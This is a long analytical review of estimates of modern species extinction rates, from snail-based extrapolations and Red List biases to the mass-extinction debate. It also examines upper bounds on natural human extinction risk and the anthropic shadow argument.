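Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, estimate the losses that the Red List leaves out. By their estimate, 7.5 to 13% of all known species, or 150,000 to 260,000 species, have died out since about 1500, compared with 882 on the Red List at the time.

Cowie and colleagues start from an earlier study that drew a random sample of 200 land snail species worldwide and asked experts about each one. A later reassessment suggested that 10 to 17% of the roughly 30,000 known land snail species might be extinct. They then assume that land snails are typical of all non-marine species, that non-marine species make up three-quarters of known species, and that hardly any marine species have died out. Multiplying 10% and 17% by three-quarters gives 7.5% and about 13% as the share of all known species that might be extinct.

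Random sampling is a great advantage because it prevents well-known or conspicuously extinct snails from dominating the estimate. The small sample size is a minor problem. If 20 of the 200 species were extinct, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of all land snail species that are extinct would be about 6 to 15%.

Applying the result to other animals is much riskier, and Cowie and colleagues call this assumption bold. Many land snails live in tiny areas, often on a single island. The Pacific island of Rurutu once had 19 species from one snail family that lived nowhere else, and searches of its remaining native vegetation found only empty shells. Butterflies can fly and tend to have larger ranges. Of the 973 butterfly species that the IUCN had enough data to classify, four (0.4%) were extinct. If butterflies were typical of land animals, the same calculation would give about 6,000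 extinct species, and the estimate based on snails is at least 24 times as large.

Other researchers have since cited the result without these assumptions. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* converts its totals into a rate of 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives that range as the estimated rate for the past 500 years without mentioning that it comes from a sample of snails.

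### What the Red List leaves out

Cowie and colleagues have stronger evidence for their argument that the Red List omits many extinctions. The IUCN had assessed only 1.6% of known invertebrate species, and it lacked enough data to classify more than a quarter of those. Many will probably never be classified, since about half of all mantis species are known from a single specimen each.

The IUCN also sets a high standard of proof for declaring a species extinct. Assessors must search its likely habitats at suitable times and have no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. This is meant to avoid the "Romeo Error" of giving up on a species that is still alive. The Eskimo curlew, a wading bird, was last reliably sighted in 1963, but the IUCN still classed it as critically endangered when Cowie and colleagues wrote. The caution is reasonable because missing species can reappear, as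 the Lord Howe stick insect did in 2001 after nearly a century, according to Discover.

Species that died out before anyone described them are missing too. One estimate suggests they account for up to 59% of extinctions in some vertebrate groups and regions. The share may be higher for insects, because perhaps 80% of insect species are undescribed and few leave remains as durable as a snail's shell. Cowie and colleagues' estimate doesn't include these losses, because it covers only known species.

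A different bias makes the share of extinctions among assessed species too high. Assessors may choose a little-known species because somebody suspects it is extinct. The effect can be large. Subtracting the butterflies from the combined total for butterflies and moths leaves only 69 moths with a usable assessment, of which 23 were extinct. Applying that proportion to all known moths would give about 46,500 extinct species, while treating butterflies and moths as one group gives 4,109. Neither is a sensible estimate, because the 69 moths are not a random sample.

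### The exchange of letters

In February 2025, Wiens and Saban argued in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* that extinction at its present pace is unlikely to eliminate 75% of species, the usual threshold for a mass extinction. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine objected in a letter to the same journal. Wiens and Saban replied in August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

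Cowie and his co-authors objected on scientific grounds that Wiens and Saban had divided the number of known extinctions by the number of all known species, which assumes that no unassessed species has gone extinct. They wanted to divide by the number of assessed species. For molluscs, the choice of divisor changes the resulting fraction more than tenfold.

| Mollusc extinctions | Divided by | Share lost | E/MSY |
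|---|---|---|---|
| 299 on the Red List | About 83,600 known species | 0.4% | 7 |
| 638 on a specialists' list | About 80,000 known species | 0.8% | 16 |
| 299 on the Red List | 6,559 species assessed with enough data | 4.6% | 91 |
| Estimate from the random sample | Land snails only | 10–17% | 200–340 |

The objection is correct about the first two rates, which are too low because many unassessed species may be extinct. But Cowie and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2022 that the third rate is too high, because assessors are more likely to assess species that are extinct. The objection applies much less to Wiens and Saban's September study of genera, because its main denominator is assessed genera.

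The title of the August reply points to another scientific question, whether a mass extinction has begun. Cowie and colleagues had written in 2022 that a mass extinction, defined as the loss of 75% of species, had not yet occurred but had probably started. The claim that it has started is a forecast that losses will reach 75%. If their estimated losses continued at the same proportional rate, that would happen in about 5,000 to 9,000 years. At the rate calculated from the 882 extinctions on the Red List and the total number of known species, it would take about 1.6 million years, during which many new species would evolve.

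Cowie also made a political objection in the letter, writing that denying or playing down a sixth mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen" (quoted in The Spectator, 2025). Saban, whom Stolte quotes in the university's account, instead fears that the problem will seem insurmountable if people compare it to an asteroid impact. Both are predictions about how the public will react, not evidence of how many species have died out. Wiens and Saban also argue that people should prevent every extinction they would otherwise cause, whether or not the total amounts to a mass extinction.

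### From assessed species to the rest

Wiens and Saban offer several reasons to think that unassessed groups haven't suffered much heavier losses. They found no significant relationship between the share of genera assessed and the share extinct among 11 classes of animals, but a test on so few classes could easily miss a real one. A better argument is that fish, amphibians, lizards and snakes have lost few genera even though the IUCN has assessed most of them. Wiens and Saban also found 32 insect genera in which the IUCN had assessed only extinct species even though other species in those genera survive, which suggests that it seeks out extinct insects to assess.

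If the assessed insects were representative, the loss of 0.16% of their genera would imply about 139 more extinct genera among the unassessed ones. Wiens and Saban think this is probably too high because the assessments are biased towards extinct species. But their method also has a downward bias, which is small for birds but large for insects. A genus enters the denominator when the IUCN has assessed one of its species, but it normally counts as extinct only if the number of extinct species matches the number described. An insect genus with several species, only one of them assessed, therefore can't count as extinct even if all of them have died out.

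The inference from assessed to unassessed species is therefore reasonable for well-covered groups such as fish but weak for insects, which make up about half of known species. The low figure for genera doesn't refute the high one for species, since a smaller proportion of genera than of species usually dies out. A random sample of insects, with a serious search for each species, would help more than another analysis of the same list.

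### From islands to continents

About 20% of species live only on islands, but 76% of the extinct genera did. If genera are distributed roughly as species are, an island genus was about 13 times as likely to die out as a mainland one. Applying the overall extinction rate to the mainland would overstate past losses there more than threefold.

The causes of extinction also differ between islands and the mainland. The editorial *Islands* links the loss of the Christmas Island shrew to black rats, which brought new diseases, and to other invasive animals. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and face habitat destruction instead. An extinction rate based on island invasions is therefore poor evidence of how many species will be lost when continental forests are cleared.

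Extrapolating from past extinctions could overstate or understate future losses. Past island losses may exaggerate the danger to widespread mainland species, but low mainland losses in the past don't show that those species will survive a growing threat. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions were weak predictors of which groups are now at risk, which undermines optimistic extrapolations as much as pessimistic ones.

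The distinction between islands and continents is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. Cowie and colleagues point out that caves, mountain tops, desert springs and limestone outcrops can isolate species just as the sea does. Some freshwater snails live in only one spring. The freshwater losses in Wiens and Saban's data fit this argument, since rivers and lakes can isolate species too. The island record may therefore be a fair guide for some mainland species with very small ranges, though less so where the threats differ.

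### Delay in declaring a species extinct

A list of extinctions is always least complete for recent years, because assessors wait before they declare a species extinct. Suppose that species die out at a steady rate, and that each year assessors have a 2% chance of recognising any given loss. They will have recognised 87% of the losses from a century ago, 64% of those from 50 years ago and 18% of those from ten years ago. Extinctions would therefore seem to have fallen by almost 80% over that period, even though the true rate hadn't changed.

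The dates can add to this effect. Wiens and Saban generally date an extinction by the last record of the species, but the species may have survived long after that, just as it may survive long after its last known fossil. If someone collected a snail or beetle species only once, in 1890, its extinction would generally be dated to 1890. A busy period of collecting could therefore produce an apparent peak in extinctions.

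Wiens and Saban tested their result by leaving out the 2010s, the decade most affected by delay, and the decline remained significant. They also added 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct, which partly corrects for the delay between disappearance and formal listing as extinct. Losses among these genera were highest in the 1960s. In the combined data, the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s still had the most extinctions, but some decades from the 1960s to the 2000s also had fairly high numbers.

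They conclude that delay is unlikely to be the only explanation, because the decline has lasted more than a century and the list includes genera lost in the 2000s and 2010s. That seems right for birds and mammals, which biologists watch closely and conservationists have helped to save. It is much less certain for insects, many of which nobody has looked for since they were discovered.

The decline may also reflect survivorship bias, in which case it offers little reassurance. The genera most vulnerable to rats and hunters may already have died out, and the survivors may be no better than the lost genera at coping with habitat loss.

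### What the label can settle

Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues argue in *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?* that the question has no single answer, because researchers define mass extinctions variously by the number of losses, the proportion lost, or either figure divided by time. Fossil data come mainly from genera of shelled sea creatures, while modern data come mainly from species on land. Bocchi and colleagues recommend better-matched data, such as counts of genera in both periods or studies of molluscs, which have good fossil and modern records.

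They also try to compare rates over equal lengths of time. They plot the rates of the five mass extinctions against their durations on logarithmic scales and extend the line to a duration of one year. This gives 1.77 genera per year with older estimates of the durations and, they write, 2.11 with newer ones. They judge the modern rate to be far lower, believing that few or no genera had died out in the past 500 years. The later count of 102 genera gives a rate of 0.2 per year.

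The calculation doesn't support such a clear conclusion. Refitting the line to the paper's table gives 2.11 as the base-10 logarithm of the second rate, so the rate should be about 130 genera per year. Because the modern figure is an average over 500 years, it should be compared with the lines at 500 years instead of one. At 500 years, the lines give about 0.03 and 0.42 genera per year, and the modern rate falls between them. Even this comparison extends a line fitted to five points to a duration far shorter than that of the shortest event, which lasted about 32,000 years.

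Bocchi and colleagues remain agnostic about the overall question, a position that is easier to defend than their comparison of rates. Once researchers choose a group, a measure and a threshold, they can determine whether the losses so far qualify as a mass extinction. The losses fall short of the 75% standard even if Cowie and colleagues' highest estimate is correct. Researchers can't tell from that result how many living species will die out or how much people would suffer as a result.

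The dispute over a sixth mass extinction also doesn't determine whether governments should act. Bocchi and colleagues argue that a mass extinction is the wrong standard for urgent action. Their example is the burst of warming 56 million years ago, which involved a carbon release comparable to today's but caused no major mass extinction. A similar change in climate could be disastrous for people even if species losses stayed far below the 75% threshold.

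## What 200,000 years of human survival imply about natural extinction risk

*Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, volcanic eruptions and epidemics for at least 200,000 years. This would be very unlikely if natural hazards often wiped out similar species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the annual risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined.

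The survival of early humans is evidence about the total natural extinction risk, because they faced undiscovered hazards as well as known ones. Adding up risk estimates for each known hazard would leave out the undiscovered ones, and scientists identified many of the known hazards only in the past century.

### From survival time to an upper bound

At an annual extinction rate μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is exp(−μ*t*), which is also the likelihood of μ given *t* years without extinction. After 200,000 years of survival, a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, has a likelihood of exp(−13.8), or about one in a million. A rate of 1 in 87,000 has a likelihood of exp(−2.3), or 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits are equivalent to about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

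The probability that the risk is so high depends on the prior as well as on the one-in-a-million likelihood. If all rates seemed equally probable beforehand, that probability is also one in a million, and a prior that favoured low rates would make it even smaller. Both results assume that the model is right. The chance that the model is wrong in some important respect is surely much greater than one in a million, so "almost certainly" deserves no more confidence than the model's assumptions.

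The limits also aren't best estimates. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explains the argument in centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about one in 500 million. Ord concludes that the risk must be below about 1 in 2,000 per century, but this is closer to a best estimate than to a firm limit, because a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 would still leave a 37% chance of surviving that long. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, estimates the annual risk as 1 divided by three times the number of years without a failure. This gives about 1 in 600,000, roughly a seventh of the 10% limit.

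Fossils of many groups fit a roughly constant extinction risk, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a constant μ. If the rate varied, the same limit would apply to its average over the record, but the risk could still have been much higher during part of that time. If humans had faced no risk for 190,000 years and all of it in the last 10,000, the 10% limit for those 10,000 years would be 1 in 4,300 per year, which is 20 times the limit for a constant rate.

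### Where the record starts

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeat the calculation with four starting dates. The first two come from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia and Morocco, although the Moroccan braincase may be more primitive. The third is an estimate of when the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, and the last is the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk with 10% likelihood | 1% likelihood | One-in-a-million likelihood |
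|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Choosing a starting date means choosing a reference class, and the choice changes the limit tenfold. The second row is well supported. Because few individuals are preserved as fossils, a species is usually older than its first known fossil. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) corrects for this with a statistical model of fossil preservation and dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to about 320,000 years ago (range 290,000 to 370,000).

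The last row is harder to defend. Its limit may be cautious, since early members of the genus had smaller brains and simpler tools and so may have been more vulnerable, but once the record extends beyond a single species, it is unclear where to stop. Every living human has ancestors going back almost four billion years, and putting that number into the formula would give an upper limit on annual risk of about 1 in 1.7 billion. This is absurd, because every other living species has an equally long line of ancestors, yet mammal species may die out at a rate of one per 560,000 species-years. The human line lasted by repeatedly changing into new species while most of its side branches died out, so its length is much less reassuring than the long survival of a single species would be.

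### Allowing for the observer

Humans could do this calculation only after they had learned to date fossils. If learning that always takes a very long time, any species that can do the calculation will already have survived for a long time, however dangerous its planet is. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours raised this objection with Ord in the interview, and Ord conceded that it leads to complications about reference classes.

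Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the necessary step "observerhood", the point at which a species can collect and analyse reliable data on its own survival. They then ask how often a species that reached observerhood before dying out would last 200,000 years, rather than how often any species would. The answer depends on how observerhood comes about, so they try four models of that process.

In the simplest model, observerhood depends on a single chance event with a constant annual rate θ, such as a mutation that makes language possible. The adjusted likelihood is

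((θ + μ)/θ) exp(−μ*t*) − (μ/θ) exp(−(μ + θ)*t*)

When θ is large, observers appear almost at once and the formula reduces to exp(−μ*t*), with no bias. When θ is extremely small, it approaches (1 + μ*t*) exp(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the bias then makes the record about 15 times as likely, but its probability is still only about 15 in a million. Correcting for the bias raises the strict limit only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the 10% limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 51,000. The bias can't get any larger than this in this model, even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear.

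The bias stays below a factor of two because species that survive to become observers must do so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and typically takes a million years to become observers. Very few species will get that far, and those that do will take only about 1,000 years on average. They then last another 1,000 years on average, because past survival doesn't lower their future risk. Their average lifespan is therefore 2,000 years, which is twice the normal length but far short of humanity's 200,000.

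Two other models weaken this protection. In one, the rate of reaching observerhood rises over time, perhaps because larger populations produce more new ideas. In the other, a species has to complete several steps in order, such as tools, language and writing. With two steps and the same rates as before, a typical observer would have about 2,000 years of history instead of 1,000, and each extra step would lengthen that history.

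A 200,000-year record would be unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year only if the rate of reaching observerhood increased with the thirteenth power of time. Among species that reached observerhood, fewer than one in a trillion would then do so within 10,000 years, and only about 1% within 100,000. The model in which observerhood takes several steps would need a similarly large number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to be so confident that observerhood arrives late.

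In the most extreme model, observerhood requires a fixed number of years, τ. The adjusted likelihood is exp(−μ(*t* − τ)), so the years before τ provide no evidence. If τ is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 count, and the 10% limit weakens from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 4,300. If τ is 200,000 years, there is no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. If the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 per year and observerhood takes exactly 200,000 years, the probability of lasting that long is exp(−20), or about one in 485 million (the paper gives one in 200 million). If we allow for luck on this scale, we should also allow for other kinds, such as a species developing science unusually fast. At the same extinction rate, a species would have a 37% chance of surviving its first 10,000 years. Early observers would therefore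 outnumber late ones unless the chance of developing science within that time were below about one in 180 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that it is so low.

To show that the timing could vary, they point out that modern behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that the early steps didn't follow a fixed timetable, but it is weaker evidence about the later steps, because the first communities to make art didn't go on to develop science early. The case against the fixed-time model therefore rests mainly on a judgement about odds. Philosophers also dispute whether survivors need such a correction at all, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against the supposed bias.

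### Checking the limit against other records

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their limit against records with less observer bias by comparing it with the extinction rates of mammals and of other hominins, the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. They also compare it with the frequency of known hazards and of mass extinctions. The table converts these figures to events per million years.

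| Record | Events per million years |
|---|---|
| Strict limit from 200,000 years | 69 |
| 10% limit from 200,000 years | 12 |
| 10% limit from 2 million years | 1.2 |
| Mammal species, from fossils | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Primate species, from evolutionary trees | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Hominin species, from average lifespans | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Asteroids at least 5 km across | 0.17 |
| Flood basalts (vast outpourings of lava) | 0.03 |
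| Mass extinctions, counting 5 or 18 | 0.009 to 0.03 |

All of these rates are far below the two limits based on 200,000 years. At the highest mammal rate, a species would have a 70% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so humans did not need unusual luck to survive this long. Humans may also be safer than most mammals because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

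The limit based on the whole genus fits less well, because the highest mammal rate and most hominin estimates exceed it. A genus can outlast many of its species, so this isn't a contradiction, but it is a reason not to use 1 in 870,000 as a limit for a single species. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) nevertheless quotes that figure, though it adds a warning from Baum about the fragility of modern civilisation.

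Known hazards pass the test too, although large volcanic eruptions complicate the comparison. Older research found that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur about once every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 reassessment put the figure at once every 17,000 years. That is several times more frequent than the 10% limit allows for extinctions. (The paper describes this rate as exceeding the strict limit too, but it falls slightly short.) If the newer figure is right, humans have probably lived through about a dozen such eruptions. If each one were certain to kill everybody, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about eight in a million, so most of them must be survivable.

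The most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, also provides a test of whether humans were just lucky. People in South Africa thrived before and after it, and sediment from Lake Malawi shows no sign of a severe volcanic winter. These findings count against some researchers' argument that the eruption nearly wiped humans out, though neither rules out a brief disaster. Stronger evidence is that most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time. If Toba had been a catastrophe that usually kills species like humans, their closest relatives should have suffered badly too.

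The hazards that could plausibly cause extinction add up to about 0.2 events per million years, with nearly all of that from asteroids at least 5 km across and very little from stellar explosions. The 10% limit is more than 50 times higher, so survival alone can't rule out unknown natural dangers much larger than the known ones. The mammal record gives a tighter limit. It also shows that species don't usually die out in sudden catastrophes. Many are lost to gradual environmental change or to competitors.

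### Hominin lifespans and the choice of the survivor

Humans' closest relatives should be the best comparison, but estimates of how long they lasted vary widely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two figures from *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record* (Robinson, Campbell and colleagues, 2018), a study of whether one species of *Australopithecus* could have been an ancestor of *Homo*. The study gives an average hominin lifespan of 620,000 years, or 970,000 when the error in the dates is included. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe both figures as medians and attribute the higher one to a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

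Robinson and colleagues find that the species in their data set lasted an average of only 430,000 years. The average rises to 500,000 when they leave out *Homo sapiens*, which is not extinct, and species known from a single site. It rises to 620,000 when they also merge species that many researchers consider the same, and to 970,000 when they also allow for dating error. Each step is defensible; a single site, for example, usually can't show how long a species lasted. But together the steps more than double the average, and dropping poorly known species could also remove some that really were short-lived.

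Van Holstein and Foley's correction for missing fossils has an even larger effect. In the dates they started from, Neanderthal fossils span about 90,000 years, but their model gives the species a lifespan of about 830,000 years. This estimate is very uncertain because the species could have originated anywhere from about 390,000 to 1.3 million years ago.

These data can also help with a form of survivorship bias that the observerhood models don't address. Several human species once existed, and the analysis follows the only one that survived. Suppose ten similar lineages could each have produced scientists and faced the same independent risk. The likelihood is then the probability that at least one lasts 200,000 years, which is 1 − (1 − exp(−μ*t))^10. Setting this to 10% roughly doubles the limit on annual risk, from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 44,000. The strict limit moves only from 1 in 14,000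 to about 1 in 12,000. Selecting the survivor from a small number of lineages therefore weakens the limits, but not enough to conceal a very high risk.

A better remedy is to include the species that died out. In van Holstein and Foley's corrected dates, the six extinct species of *Homo* and the one living species lasted 7.7 to 8.7 million years in total. Six extinctions over that time give a rate of 0.7 to 0.8 per million species-years (E/MSY), or about one per 1.3 to 1.5 million species-years. This rate is well below the limits based on 200,000 years of human survival, even though it counts every extinction in the sample.

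The cross-checks therefore correct much of the bias from choosing the surviving lineage, but not all of it. Six extinctions are too few for a precise rate, and short-lived species are the most likely to have left no fossils, which makes the estimate too low. Other errors raise it, because a species can disappear from the record by evolving into another one, and *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive some of its relatives extinct, a danger it doesn't face itself. The true rate could easily be a few times higher or lower than the estimate, but it would have to be about 15 times higher to reach even the 10% limit.

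### Dangers that the record doesn't cover

The limit applies only to risks that early humans also faced and that have not grown since, so it does not cover nuclear weapons. For a danger that has existed for 80 years, the same method gives a weak limit, ruling out only annual risks above about 3% at the 10% level.

Natural disease doesn't meet the second condition, because farming and travel have changed how infections start and spread. Ord therefore doesn't class pandemics as a natural risk. The old record still provides a starting point. If natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the strict limit, or at least 870 under the limit for the genus.

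Ord thinks humans have become safer from most other natural hazards. They lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, so a change in that continent's climate could have threatened them all. They now live on many continents and grow many crops.

Baum doubts that the record is so informative, because the effects of a natural hazard depend on the society it strikes. A severe solar storm would have been harmless to Stone Age people but could disable the electrical grids that billions of people now rely on. An asteroid too small to threaten the species could explode over a nuclear-armed country, whose leaders might mistake it for an attack. Baum accepts that humans can probably survive any common natural hazard, given that they have survived for 200,000 years, but considers the record at most weak evidence about other natural hazards.

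This criticism is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and industrial society is only about 250. Applied to those 250 years, the method would rule out only annual collapse risks above about 1%, and even that assumes that society hasn't changed over the period. A limit on extinction risk alone may therefore leave out much of the risk of existential catastrophe.

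The criticism is weaker for extinction itself. A solar storm that destroyed modern infrastructure would probably leave far more people alive, in far more places, than existed during most of the Stone Age. For natural extinction risk to have increased, those survivors would have to be less able to survive than Stone Age people, or the disaster would have to set off something worse, such as a nuclear war. Both are possible, and Baum doesn't try to estimate the probability of either.

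Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risks humans have created are probably greater than the natural ones. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strict limit for natural causes. But they chose the one-in-a-thousand figure for the sake of argument, and if it were one in ten thousand, the lower of Kennedy's odds would put the risk below that limit. As Ord says in the interview, a low natural risk doesn't show that the new risks are high.

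## Whether having survived biases the record: the anthropic shadow

The record of human survival puts an upper limit on estimates of the natural extinction risk, but only survivors could have compiled it. Some researchers conclude that survivors see too few catastrophes in their past and therefore underestimate the danger. Ćirković proposed a formula for the size of this error in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that survivors who use all their evidence make this error.

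### How the shadow would work

Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it if it does. People can be alive at the end of the period because nothing happened, which has a probability of 1 − *P*, or because a catastrophe struck and they survived, which has a probability of *PQ*. The probability that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is therefore

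*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Both papers use the example of a Toba-scale volcanic eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have such an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of them. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with people, 50 (9%) would have an eruption in their past, while the true risk is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

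The gap grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. The table keeps the true risk at 50%.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe | Survivors with one in their past | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.5-fold |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 50-fold |
| 0% | None | Unlimited |

In the last row, survivors can never find a trace of the catastrophe, however often it strikes. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that nobody could survive. They use this to criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe, made by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees in 1983. Hut and Rees reasoned that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years and have destroyed neither. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no physicist could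 have observed the Earth's destruction.

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the shadow affects a hazard if the hazard could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain, and if researchers estimate that frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description well. Asteroids and exploding stars fit it less well, because astronomers can search for asteroids with telescopes and count explosions in other galaxies, and neither method depends on the Earth having survived. Ćirković and colleagues also plot the ages and sizes of known craters, and none of the largest are recent. This is weak evidence of a shadow, because the plot would look much the same if large impacts were rare.

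### Whether survival counts as evidence

The formula predicts what survivors will find if the risk is known, but risk analysts want to estimate the risk from what survivors have found.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in each period is either 50% or 10%, and both seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that humans have a 10% chance of surviving a catastrophe. One period has passed, and the record shows no catastrophe.

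| | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the period | 55% | 91% |
| Chance of a quiet past, given survival | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| Chance of surviving with a quiet past | 50% | 90% |

If survival counts as evidence, the likelihoods are those in the last row, and the probability of the lower risk is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. An analyst who didn't consider observers would get the same answer. If survival is instead treated as guaranteed under each hypothesis, the likelihoods are those in the middle row, and the probability of the lower risk is 52%.

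The dispute is about which calculation is right, and the choice matters more as the record grows. After ten quiet periods, the first calculation gives 99.7% and the second gives 70%. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, the second would stay at 50% no matter how many quiet periods passed.

Thomas defends the first calculation and argues that the second neglects a base rate. Survivors see few catastrophes in their past partly because they survived, so such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But that anyone survived is also evidence of safety, and the two effects cancel out.

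The cancellation is easier to see when the record includes a catastrophe. Suppose that people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption, an observed frequency of 9%. Survivors would typically find this frequency if the true risk were 50%, and among survivors this record is 3.9 times as likely at a risk of 50% as at a risk of 9%. But people are about 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods at the lower risk (a 39% chance) as at the higher one (0.14%). Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by 72 to 1.

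The effects cancel exactly because, for a given number of eruptions, the chance of surviving them all depends only on how deadly they are, not on how often they happen. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more from the dog's silence about how likely the coin is to land heads.

A second model in *Anthropic Shadow* supports the critics. Ćirković and colleagues extend their example to *N* opportunities for disaster, *k* of which produced one. They treat all levels of risk and deadliness as equally likely beforehand and include the chance of surviving all *k* disasters in the likelihood. Completing the calculation gives an estimated risk of (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2) per opportunity, which is Laplace's rule with no correction for having survived.

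### Whether it matters that nobody could have seen otherwise

A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that people learn nothing from observing that they survived, because they can't observe their own extinction. Thomas answers that the strength of evidence doesn't depend on whether the observer could have had different evidence.

For example, a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes can catch only large fish, so she normally learns little from her catch about how many small fish are in the pond. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that it has no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one.

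The same is true of ordinary survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from finding that none of them has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. We therefore need an argument to establish whether humanity's survival is more like the first case or the second.

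Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where extinction is impossible. Jill studies the Earth's history and finds some eruptions, none of them fatal to all life. She could have found a dead planet, so survival does not bias her evidence, and she should expect the true risk to be close to the observed frequency. Jack can know everything that Jill knows about both planets. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Given everything else they know, neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so they should reach the same estimate.

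Thomas argues that no version of this example produces a shadow, but acknowledges a disputed premise: that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers might prefer to match beliefs to chances in an imaginary earlier state, in which people don't yet know who they are. Learning one's identity would then favour worlds with fewer people, because each person is a larger share of a small population. If one possible world had ten people and another had 100, the shift would favour the smaller by a factor of ten. On this view, the example no longer works like a series of coin tosses. But the shift would affect Jill as well as Jack, so it wouldn't come from the impossibility of observing one's own extinction.

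Thomas also rejects the corrections for "observerhood" that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to humanity's 200,000 years of survival. People know both that observers have appeared and that the species has lasted this long. When the likelihood includes both facts, the corrections disappear from all the Snyder-Beattie models, and the 10% limit on annual extinction risk stays at 1 in 87,000.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

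Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a reference class, which here means a set of observers rather than past events. Under the self-indication assumption, people should treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Self-sampling lets a person draw conclusions from very little evidence. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who was born in Wales, has spent her life in a cell and has never learned the population of any country. If she starts out thinking that every possible split of people between Wales and the United States is equally likely, her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales is larger from 50% to 75%. Self-indication has a stranger consequence, known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. It favours universes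 with many observers so strongly that a philosopher could feel sure of a cosmological theory without making any astronomical observations.

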